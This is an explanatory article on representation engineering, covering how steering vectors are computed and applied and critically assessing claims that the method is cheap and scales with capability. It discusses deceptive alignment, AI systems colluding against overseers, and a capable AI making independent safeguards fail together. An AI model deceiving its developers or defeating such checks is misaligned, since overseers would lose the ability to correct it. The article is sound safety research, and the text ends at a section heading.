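# Representation engineering as low-cost fine-tuning: its performance cost and its dependence on finding what drives a behaviour

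## How representation engineering reads and changes a model's internal state

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for controlling a large language model by changing the numbers it computes while it processes text. A researcher who wants more honest answers, for example, first looks for a pattern in those numbers that appears with truthful answers but not with false ones. The researcher then strengthens that pattern and checks whether the answers become more truthful. The most common version does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

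The method emerged in 2023. Alex Turner and colleagues steered a model by taking the difference between its internal states on two prompts and adding that difference to its internal states as it processed other text. Li and colleagues used a similar edit to make a model's answers more truthful. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the field and applied one common recipe to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and other concepts. Two years later, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers.

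*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, October 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe and rates representation engineering among the better ones. Dung and Mai describe it as "a low-cost fine-tuning procedure", see no evidence that it reduces performance much, and expect it to keep working however capable models become and however fast they improve. Their main reservation is about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals to avoid being changed or to get deployed. Whether their favourable conclusions hold depends on what the method does inside the network.

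### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the open model from Meta that Zou and colleagues used in many of their experiments, has 32 layers. For each token, this version holds a list of 4,096 numbers, which each layer updates. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Because the list always has 4,096 numbers, we can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

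A layer does not overwrite the list. It computes something from the list and adds the result:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the list as it arrives at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is everything the layer does with it: an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea, and Wehner and colleagues compare the stream to the intermediate memory of a running program. The addition matters for steering because every later layer receives a vector added to the stream at layer 10, although a later layer may also write something that cancels it.

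The intelligible effect of adding a single vector is usually explained by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If so, the further an activation extends along the honesty direction, the more strongly honesty is present in the model's processing at that point. The oldest evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong form, that all of them are, and find much better support for the weak form. One counterexample they cite is the state of a game board, which a network trained on game moves appeared to encode non-linearly. Other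 researchers have proposed that at least some concepts are represented as clusters, circles or curved surfaces, which a method that only pushes along a straight line would handle badly.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more features than that. It can fit them in if the directions are only close to perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. The directions then overlap. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that pushing along one can therefore shift other features too, and that several pushes applied together can amplify or cancel each other.

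### Reading a concept from the activations

Zou and colleagues call their reading procedure Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain imaging. *Representation Engineering*, a plain-language account from the Center for AI Safety, where several of them work, compares LAT to an MRI scan, which shows the parts of a brain that become active during a task. Researchers use LAT to look for what changes in a network when the task changes. The procedure has three steps.

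The first step is to design stimuli, which are texts that should make the concept vary. For a concept such as happiness, the researcher puts each text into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in it and stops just before the answer. When Zou and colleagues fed in bare scenarios without the template, their readings were much less accurate. Behaviours need a different design, because the aim is to record the model's activations while it is carrying out the behaviour. To find honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements and placed each one after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, then after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The statement is identical in both versions, so any difference in the activations should come from the instruction. Two texts matched in this way are called a contrast pair.

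Next, the researcher runs the stimuli through the model and records the activations at chosen tokens. For concepts, the default is the last token of the template, because the model is about to produce its judgement there and the activation should contain it. The tokens that name the concept are an alternative. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues record the activations at every token of the response, because they reason that a model answering dishonestly has to do so at each word. A single pair of texts therefore yields many pairs of activations.

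The last step fits a linear model to the collected activations. Zou and colleagues subtract one activation from the other within each pair and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. The first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, becomes the reading vector $v$. Standard PCA subtracts the average first, so if every difference ran from dishonest to honest, the part common to all of them would be removed. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the order of subtraction in every other pair or by shuffling the pairs.

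Reading a new text is then very simple. The researcher records its activation $h$ at the same layer and token and takes the dot product with the direction:

$$\text{score} = h \cdot v = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_d v_d$$

A large positive score means that the activation extends far along the direction, a negative score that it extends the other way.

The method needs little data. Zou and colleagues give 5 to 128 stimuli as the typical range, although their appendix applies the same numbers to pairs, which would double the count. They call the procedure unsupervised, which is fair for finding the direction itself, because unlabelled texts often suffice. But PCA does not determine which end of its axis represents honesty, and some layers give much better readings than others, so researchers still need a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer, and 25 were enough in one experiment.

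The reading vector for honesty correctly classified over 90 per cent of held-out examples by whether the model had been told to be honest or dishonest. For other concepts, accuracy ranged from 72.5 per cent (power) to 92.6 per cent (probability). The honesty figure may not reflect honesty itself, because a vector that detected only the wording of the instruction could also achieve it. Zou and colleagues also tried scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to, and the vector's scores rose where the model's answer turned false. They showed this only in individual examples and left a full evaluation of lie detection to later work.

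Many researchers now skip PCA and use the difference of means. They average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-})$$

With matched pairs, the difference of means equals the average of the paired differences, so it uses the same information as LAT with one fewer step. Turner and colleagues originally used a single pair, but Wehner and colleagues report that later experiments found better directions with larger sets. They also report a criticism of the PCA version, that the direction of greatest spread need not be the one that leads from negative examples to positive ones. It also matters in practice that PCA returns a direction of length one, while the difference of means has a length equal to the distance between the two averages.

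### Changing the activations

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Zou and colleagues describe three operations, in which $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is the activation that replaces it.

Addition is the most widely used:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model toward the concept, and a negative value pushes it away. In one of Zou and colleagues' demonstrations, a model correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain, but said the highest mountain was in the United States after they subtracted the honesty vector. Adding the same vector restored true answers when the prompt had told the model to lie.

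The sign-dependent operation looks at the score first:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \text{sign}(h \cdot v) \, v$$

This method adds the vector to activations with a positive score and subtracts it from those with a negative score. This strengthens whatever leaning an activation already has, whereas plain addition would push honest and dishonest activations in the same direction.

Projection removes the concept:

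$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}} \, v$$

The fraction measures how much of $v$ the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount, so the score becomes zero for every input. The formula has no steering strength, and the length of $v$ cancels out, so projection leaves less to tune than addition does.

None of these formulas specifies where to intervene. Researchers may steer at one layer or at many, and at every output token or only at the end of the prompt, relying on the effect to carry forward. They usually choose by testing options on a small validation set. Run-time steering changes the model's internal state while it generates text, leaves the weights unchanged, and has to be repeated on every new input. It is not entirely distinct from changing the weights, because, as Wehner and colleagues note, adding a constant vector to the output of a feed-forward layer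 is mathematically the same as changing that layer's bias, the constant term among its weights.

A fixed steering vector has an obvious limitation: it pushes in the same direction whatever the input. Zou and colleagues' remedy is the contrast vector, which they compute afresh for each input. Suppose a user asks a question $x$. The model processes the question once with an instruction to answer truthfully, $x^{+}$, and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, $x^{-}$. The difference between the two activations,

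$$c(x) = h(x^{+}) - h(x^{-})$$

then takes the place of $v$ in the addition formula as the model processes the original question. The direction now reflects what truthfulness would mean for this particular question.

When this is done at several layers, each change alters the input to later layers, so contrast vectors computed in advance would be out of date. Zou and colleagues therefore start at the earliest target layer, apply the change, compute the vector for the next target layer with that change in place, and continue upwards. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they used a strength of 0.25 at every third layer from layer 8 on.

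They compared the two kinds of vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 chose the true answer 31.0 per cent of the time without intervention, 34.1 per cent with a fixed reading vector and 47.9 per cent with contrast vectors. The 13-billion-parameter version went from 35.9 to 42.4 and 54.0 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the direction to each question. These scores measure only the behaviour that the intervention was meant to improve, not its effect on the model's other abilities.

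### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had two numbers each instead of thousands. Two honest examples give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two dishonest ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The honest average is (4, 2) and the dishonest average is (1, 2), so the difference of means is

$$v = (4, 2) - (1, 2) = (3, 0)$$

The second coordinate varies within both groups but averages 2 in each, so the direction points only along the first coordinate.

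A new text produces the activation (2, 1). Its score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. Steering with a strength of 0.5 adds half the direction, which gives (2, 1) + (1.5, 0) = (3.5, 1). Projection divides the score of 6 by the squared length of the direction, 9, to get two thirds. It then subtracts two thirds of (3, 0), which is (2, 0), and leaves (0, 1). A second text, with the activation (−2, 1), shows how the operations differ.

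| Operation | Starting from (2, 1) | Starting from (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 1), score 6 | (−2, 1), score −6 |
| Addition, strength 0.5 | (3.5, 1), score 10.5 | (−0.5, 1), score −1.5 |
| Sign-dependent, strength 0.5 | (3.5, 1), score 10.5 | (−3.5, 1), score −10.5 |
| Projection | (0, 1), score 0 | (0, 1), score 0 |

Addition moves both activations to the right by the same amount. The sign-dependent operation moves them further apart. Projection sends them to the same point because they differed only in the first coordinate, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two texts at this position.

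PCA would find the same axis here. The paired differences, (2, 0) and (4, 0), both lie along the first coordinate, so the reading vector is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on which sign is chosen. With (1, 0), a steering strength of 0.5 moves the activation (2, 1) only to (2.5, 1). The same coefficient produces a push three times as large under one procedure as under the other, so steering strengths from different experiments are not comparable unless the lengths of the vectors are known.

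If contrast pairs are chosen carelessly, the direction can capture something besides honesty. Suppose both dishonest examples had instead come out at (1, 1), perhaps because they were shorter and the second coordinate tracks length. The dishonest average would be (1, 1) and the direction (3, 1). Adding half of it to (2, 1) gives (3.5, 1.5), which changes length along with honesty, and the mistake would not be visible in the arithmetic. The same problem arises in real experiments. If a researcher builds pairs from two-option questions and the honest answer is always A, the direction will partly encode the letter. Wehner and colleagues therefore recommend randomising the order.

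### Fine-tuning, circuits and the measures of cost

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of data, which changes its weights. Run-time steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not fine-tuning in this ordinary sense. Dung and Mai's phrase therefore fits only the trained-in versions of the method they describe, in which a researcher fine-tunes the weights until the model produces the shifted activations on its own.

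Those versions often rely on low-rank adapters. The weights in a layer form large grids of numbers, or matrices. Instead of altering such a matrix $W$ directly, an adapter leaves it frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, the rank Zou and colleagues used, has a $B$ with 8 columns and an $A$ with 8 rows. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, and training changes only these. After training, one can add the product $BA$ to $W$, which leaves the model the same size and shape as before.

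A circuit is a set of connected components inside the network, such as attention heads and neurons, that together carry out a computation. For example, researchers have traced a circuit that links the text of an answer in a multiple-choice question to the letter in front of it. A direction, by contrast, describes the state of the network at one place, and does not by itself show which components produced that state or which ones go on to use it. Dung and Mai write that representation engineering detects the circuits that drive a behaviour, whereas Zou and colleagues introduced it as an alternative to the study of circuits.

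The safety tax is what a developer has to give up to make a system safe. Dung and Mai stress that this need not be money and is often mainly performance. They give the example of building only AI systems at the level of 2010. Nobody would need to fear a catastrophe from such systems, but few developers would sacrifice so much performance. Even an effective technique may therefore protect no one if its safety tax is high, because developers won't use it.

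For representation engineering, the performance cost matters most. This is the loss of performance on tasks unrelated to the behaviour the intervention targets, as when steering a model towards honesty makes it worse at algebra. Side effects are a broader class that includes any unintended change, even changes in behaviour that ability tests would not detect, such as a greater readiness to comply with dangerous requests.

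Researchers usually estimate how much an intervention reduces performance by running the same model on a standard test with and without it. One such test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. A model can answer each question with a single letter, so MMLU mostly tests stored knowledge, and an intervention has little time to cause errors.

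GSM8K contains about 8,500 arithmetic word problems at primary-school level. Each takes several steps of reasoning, which the model normally writes out, but only the final number is graded. One mistake in the steps usually makes that number wrong, so a disturbance too slight to change a model's MMLU answers can still lower its GSM8K score. The strongest models of 2026 score highly on both tests, so neither is good for ranking them, but a drop in one model's score after steering is still informative.

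Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model assigned probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options at each step. Lower perplexity is better. Experimenters use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some compute the steered model's perplexity on ordinary human text to check whether steering has harmed its general grasp of language. Others compute an unmodified model's perplexity on text the steered model wrote, where a high value suggests that the output has become incoherent. Neither method measures whether the content is correct, and a fluent wrong answer can have a very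 low perplexity.

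## The case that it is cheap and keeps working as models improve

Dung and Mai argue in only a few sentences that representation engineering is cheap and keeps working as models improve. Most of their paper is about the wider question of whether the techniques that developers rely on to make AI systems safe would all fail in the same circumstances. Their argument for the method is best understood as part of their answer to that question.

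### Why safeguards need to fail separately

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power usually use several safeguards, each of which should be enough on its own, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. This is called defence in depth. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it, and they doubt that any single technique could be reliable enough for a catastrophic risk.

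One safeguard that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of one in a hundred. Ten much worse safeguards, each failing with probability 0.1, do far better if their failures are independent:

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

If ten safeguards each have a 0.1 chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if they always fail together, the chance is 0.1, the same as with one safeguard.

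Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere in between, and a little correlation does a lot of damage. Suppose that one condition, which has a probability of 0.01, defeats all ten. Otherwise they fail independently, at a rate (about 0.091) that keeps the total for each at 0.1. Then

$$P(\text{all fail}) = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.091^{10} \approx 0.01$$

Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared condition, and the total is a hundred million times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently. An eleventh safeguard would barely help if the same condition defeated it, but one that failed only a tenth of the time under that condition would cut the risk to about 0.001. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but under the same conditions as the others.

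Independence is hard to get in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs often shared failures. The paper also reports that the errors of different models grow more correlated as the models become more capable. The finding applies fairly directly to the several alignment techniques that use one model to check another.

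A safeguard can also fail because its safety tax is high, since a developer who accepts the tax risks losing ground to competitors who don't. For this reason, Dung and Mai expect private companies at the frontier to refuse the techniques with the highest safety tax. They put reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at the other extreme. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Companies would use it even if they cared nothing about catastrophes, because it makes models more useful and stops them from insulting customers.

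### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They check seven techniques against seven such conditions. Besides representation engineering and RLHF, the techniques are:

- **RLAIF**, which replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from another AI that follows written principles.
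- **Weak-to-strong generalisation**, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model and hopes that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate**, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification**, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems to solve, and a stronger system then learns from the combined result.
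- **Scientist AI**, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own.

Two of the failure modes, a safety tax too large to accept and early deceptive alignment, are already familiar. A third is failure at very high capability or when capability jumps suddenly. Another is collusion, in which AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers. In emergent misalignment, a recent discovery, fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it behave badly across many unrelated subjects. Some techniques also fail if judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it. The last failure mode is dangerous generalisation, for example when a model behaves well in situations like those in training but differently elsewhere.

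In the table, a tick means the technique does not have the failure mode, a cross means it does, and a question mark means it is unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging not easier | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
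| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all have a low safety tax, but their rows are nearly identical, so a developer who combines them gets little extra protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few crosses, but both have one under safety tax. Representation engineering is the only technique with a tick in both of the first two columns. If those ticks are right, a company could add it to its existing methods at a low safety tax, and it would keep working in several conditions where those methods fail.

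### The argument, step by step

Dung and Mai defend the two ticks in three sentences. With the steps they leave implicit written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Representation engineering is a low-cost fine-tuning procedure.
2. There is no evidence that it causes a significant loss of performance.
3. Therefore its safety tax is low enough that developers will pay it.
4. Representation engineering detects the circuits that drive a behaviour.
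5. Therefore it will probably work on models with arbitrarily high performance.
6. The speed and suddenness of AI progress make little difference to whether it works.
7. Therefore extreme or discontinuous capability growth is not a failure mode for it.

Dung and Mai make factual claims about the method's low cost and the detection of circuits. Their claim that there is no evidence of a performance loss is also factual, but it concerns the research literature. It could be true either because researchers looked for a loss and found little or because few of them looked. Dung and Mai cite no measurement of performance in the passage, and the two works they cite there support other points, on emergent misalignment and on deception. How well "no evidence of a loss" supports "a low safety tax" therefore depends entirely on how thorough the testing has been.

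The step from circuits to models of any capability is also an inference. It assumes that researchers can still find what drives a behaviour in a much stronger model, and that changing it will still change the behaviour. Dung and Mai partly acknowledge this at the start of their paper, where they mention that the method might fail if important behaviours have no stable internal representations. They also assert, without giving a reason, that the speed of progress hardly matters. A natural reason is that researchers compute directions afresh for each finished model, whereas a method like weak-to-strong generalisation needs each generation of models to be good enough to supervise the next.

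### Why more capable models might not be a problem

The best support for the inference comes from a point Dung and Mai make under another heading, that RLHF breaks down once a model says things its human raters cannot check. Representation engineering does not require anyone to check the model's hardest answers. A researcher can build contrast pairs from simple statements, compute a direction for honesty, and apply it to questions no human could answer. If the model uses the same direction for easy and hard questions, the researcher gets honest answers to both, even as the model comes to know more.

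In *Activation vectors are really, really cool*, a forum thread on what steering research is good for, one contributor argued for using contrast pairs to find a model's beliefs. The researcher can write one version of a statement that calls it true and another that calls it false without knowing which is right. A sceptic replied that a model learned what "truthful" means from human text, so the direction this method finds may track what a human would believe. The method would then work only where human labels would have worked too. The first contributor agreed that the two possibilities are hard to tell apart but expected other methods to narrow down the candidates. Answers to easy questions cannot settle this, because human opinion on those questions is mostly correct.

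In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024), lead author of *Representation Engineering*, said that directions computed from perhaps 128 examples in a narrow format still worked with other styles of prompt and in settings where the model acted more like an agent. This is evidence that the directions generalise from one kind of text to another, but generalising from questions that humans can answer to questions they cannot is a harder test.

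His main argument was for studying networks at a higher level than individual neurons. The ideal gas law predicts a gas's behaviour from pressure, volume and temperature alone, even though the gas consists of a huge number of particles moving chaotically. Zou hopes to find similar regularities in neural networks, which he also regards as complex systems with emergent properties. He thinks the bottom-up approach, which traces individual neurons and their connections, has had trouble scaling up to complex behaviour. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) made the same criticism more strongly, arguing that years of bottom-up work had failed to give insight into how AI systems behave.

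If Zou is right, larger networks need not be harder to steer, just as a larger volume of gas is no harder to describe. But physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of the particles, so they know when they can rely on it, whereas Zou presented such laws for neural networks as something to look for. Dung and Mai also expect the method to scale, but their reason is that it detects circuits, while Zou's argument doesn't require anyone to find them. His argument is easier to defend, since finding a direction does not by itself reveal a circuit, but it leaves open whether a given direction causes the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

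*Random musings on theory of impact for activation vectors*, a forum post, suggests that if deep networks are almost linear, adding vectors exploits something fundamental about them and should keep working, or even work better, as networks grow. The author warns three times that they do not know what they are talking about. The post is useful mainly because it openly states the premise of near-linearity, which the other arguments also need.

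### Flipping a flag instead of building a circuit

*Activation vectors are really, really cool* also argues that steering changes less in a network than training does. Pre-training changes an enormous amount of information, ordinary fine-tuning changes less, and a low-rank adapter less again. On this view, adding a single vector is like flipping one flag in a program. The claimed benefit for safety is that developers know more about what they have done. After fine-tuning, they know only that the model learned some unknown circuit that fits the data, whereas after steering they know that it learned no new circuit and that an existing flag was flipped.

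"One flag" is an exaggeration if taken literally. A steering vector for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 is only 16 times smaller than a rank-8 adapter for one of the model's large matrices. The comparison also assumes, as its author says, that each direction represents one feature. If features overlap, adding one vector changes several of them.

Still, the basic point is sound for run-time steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and so cannot create new circuits. It does not rule them out when the change is trained in, because the developer then sets a target for the activations and training finds some way to reach it, which may well involve new circuits. This makes the arguments hard to combine, since Dung and Mai call the method fine-tuning and the flag argument depends on its not being fine-tuning.

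Zou called the method very cheap because it needs no labelled data, unlike fine-tuning, which requires someone to collect and curate a dataset. That comparison is about the cost of building an intervention, not how much performance the model loses. He also said that models trained with circuit breaking, a trained-in version of the method, keep essentially all their capabilities. This supports the claim of a low safety tax for that version, but it isn't evidence about vectors added at run time.

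Some defenders in the thread require much less of steering than Dung and Mai do. One argues that it need not scale to superintelligence, because if it works on roughly human-level systems, those systems could do the safety research that the next generation requires. Another calls it one more tool that adds to the benefits of prompting and fine-tuning without giving perfect control. Sceptics reply that steering is then just another training method that generalises slightly differently, and that it would be worth using only if it beat well-run RLHF, either by learning from fewer examples or by generalising better from easy cases to hard ones. One sceptic thinks it would suffice as a main alignment technique only in an "easy-mode world", where roughly good behaviour from one generation of AI is enough to help people build the next.

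### The two weaknesses they concede

Dung and Mai admit that early deceptive alignment could defeat representation engineering. Developers apply it after a model has acquired its capabilities, so a model that learned to deceive during pre-training might systematically trick the procedure or prevent people from carrying it out. Better knowledge of the network's internal mechanisms might expose the deception, but Dung and Mai do not think anyone can guarantee this.

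This concession also limits the claim about capability, though the table puts the two in separate columns. Dung and Mai describe deceptive alignment as a risk with sufficiently capable systems. If more capable models are more likely to deceive, and deception defeats the method, then higher capability makes failure more likely even if directions remain as easy to find. The claim of "arbitrarily high performance" therefore needs the condition that the model is not working against the procedure.

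The other weakness is dangerous generalisation, which is most worrying when the change is trained into the model. A developer who trains a model until its activations no longer show deception may have taught it to deceive in a way that they do not show. Zou conceded something close to this when an audience member asked whether measurements of lying were robust enough to train against. He answered that a measurement stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so developers should keep their tests separate from their training methods.

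Dung and Mai propose combining representation engineering with debate to address deception. Debate gives two systems an incentive to expose each other's falsehoods, and theoretical work suggests that the honest side can win under ideal conditions. Developers might include some debate training early enough to prevent deception from developing, then apply representation engineering. According to the table, the two techniques together leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered.

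Affordability, however, does not combine in this way. A second technique can catch deception that the first misses, but a developer who uses both takes on the overhead of both. Dung and Mai give debate a question mark for affordability because it needs several AI agents, several rounds and ultimately a human judge. They also know of no highly capable general system trained with debate, and they leave open whether the two techniques are compatible. They present the proposal as a reason to run experiments.

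### How firmly they hold the view

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and expect future evidence to revise it. Their account of representation engineering seems inconsistent in two places. They call the method low-cost in the detailed passage and give it a tick for safety tax in the table, but in the discussion they say that it and debate both have a "moderate" safety tax, higher than that of RLHF. These statements are compatible if a tick means only that developers would accept the tax. But Dung and Mai do not explain why the tax is moderate, and a moderate loss of performance is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no evidence of a significant loss. They also write in the discussion that the method is prone to deceptive alignment "but not to the others", although they list dangerous generalisation as well in both the table and the detailed passage.

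Dung and Mai published a later version in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. They did not change the passage on representation engineering, the marks in its row or the word "moderate", and they again cited no measurement of performance.

*Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack*, a Foom magazine article that its author also posted on a forum, reported the paper's findings and quoted Dung as saying there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires for AI. A commenter criticised the framework, objecting that we learn little from correlations between failures when the danger comes from an intelligent adversary. Unlike a reactor fault, a capable AI might arrange for safeguards that normally fail separately to fail together. The article's author accepted the criticism.

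*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) raised the same possibility two years before the preprint, and answered that a misaligned system would not know exactly which defences its developers had put in place. How far this protects representation engineering depends on what the model can learn about its use. The general method is in published papers, which may well be in the model's training data, but a developer need not publish the particular directions, layers and strengths it uses.

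## The case that steering buys behaviour with capability

Dung and Mai infer a low safety tax from a lack of evidence for any significant loss of performance. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), Wolf, Wies and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect a loss and reported experiments that showed one. They conclude that steering improves behaviour roughly in proportion to the steering strength, while helpfulness falls with the square of the strength. If they are right, steering inherently causes some loss, and the open question is how large it is at the strengths developers need.

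### Alignment and helpfulness as probabilities

Wolf and colleagues start with a rule that scores each possible answer to a prompt +1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is misaligned. For a request to help with a crime, a refusal would score +1 and compliance −1. Their measure of alignment is the average score:

$$B = P(\text{aligned}) - P(\text{misaligned})$$

A model that complies three times in four scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Helpfulness is the probability that the model correctly answers a question that has a correct answer, such as an exam question in medical genetics. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, but a drop in helpfulness on unrelated questions is a loss of performance.

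Both results follow from the way a model turns its last activation into probabilities. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a number for each token, the token's logit $z$, and then converts the logits:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.7. Adding a vector in the middle of the network changes the last activation, which changes every logit. Wolf and colleagues scale their vectors to length one before multiplying them by the steering strength $r$, so $r$ is also the length of the vector they add. They assume that the change in the last activation is proportional to $r$, and find this roughly true for small $r$ in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

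### Why behaviour improves

For the target behaviour, they assume that the push raises the logit of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least $gr$, where $g$ is a constant. This is plausible because the researcher computed the direction from examples that differ in just this way. The odds of an aligned answer then grow by a factor of at least $e^{gr}$. Converting the odds back into an average score gives

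$$B(r) \ge \tanh\left(\frac{gr}{2} + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right)$$

where $B_0$ is the score without steering. (The published theorem leaves out the 2, but the proof has it. Only the scale changes.) The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1, and its middle part is nearly straight, which is where the linear gain comes from.

The gain is much slower at the ends of the curve. The initial slope is proportional to $1 - B_0^2$, which is 0.75 for a model that misbehaves three times in four but only about 0.04 for one that misbehaves 99 times in 100. A deeply ingrained behaviour may therefore need strong steering before it visibly changes, and helpfulness can already be falling by then.

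A strong enough push brings the score as close to +1 as one likes, whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues count this as an advantage over aligning a model by prompting, which another prompt can always undo. But the guarantee holds only if the direction separates every aligned answer from every misaligned one. They also prove a version that tolerates some misclassified answers, but it holds only up to a certain strength of push.

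### Why helpfulness falls

For an unrelated question, Wolf and colleagues assume that the push is random with respect to the likely answers, so it is as likely to raise a wrong answer's logit relative to the correct one as to lower it. To a first approximation, these changes cancel out. They don't cancel completely because raising a logit increases its exponential by more than lowering the logit by the same amount reduces it.

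Take an invented example in which the correct answer has probability 0.6 and two wrong answers have 0.2 each. A push raises one wrong answer's logit by $y$ relative to the correct answer and lowers the other's by the same amount. The correct answer now has probability

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2e^{y} + 0.2e^{-y}}$$

With $y = 0.1$ this is 0.599, a loss of about 0.001. With $y = 1$ it is 0.493, a loss of 0.107. A push ten times as large causes a loss about ninety times as large, close to the hundred times that an exact square would give. The loss grows roughly with the square of the push because $e^{y} + e^{-y}$ is approximately $2 + y^2$, with no term in $y$ itself.

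The general proof divides the wrong answers into those that the push raises and those that it lowers, replaces each group with its average, and keeps the quadratic term. The result is an upper limit on helpfulness:

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1 - P_0)\,k\,\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2r^2\right)}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, and $c$ reflects how much noise a push of length one adds to the logits. $k$ is at most one half and accounts for the two groups being unequal. The limit does not apply when the push raises all the wrong answers or lowers all of them. With those cases included, average accuracy on four-option questions approaches chance under very strong steering.

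Because $k$ is at most one half, the limit starts above the true value and cannot drop below $P_0$ until $r$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}/c$. For the values of $c$ that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data, 0.33 to 0.66, this minimum strength is between 2.1 and 4.3. Below it, the theorem is compatible with no loss at all, so the case for a loss at small strengths depends on the experiments.

Steering should harm longer answers more, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each correct token kept 99.9 per cent of its original probability, a particular 1,000-token answer would keep only 37 per cent. This probably overstates the damage, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways and a model can sometimes fix its own errors. The formal version of the argument is also weak for long answers, because its guarantee becomes less certain with every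 token and is meaningless after five tokens if ten candidates share most of the probability.

### How the experiments compare with the bounds

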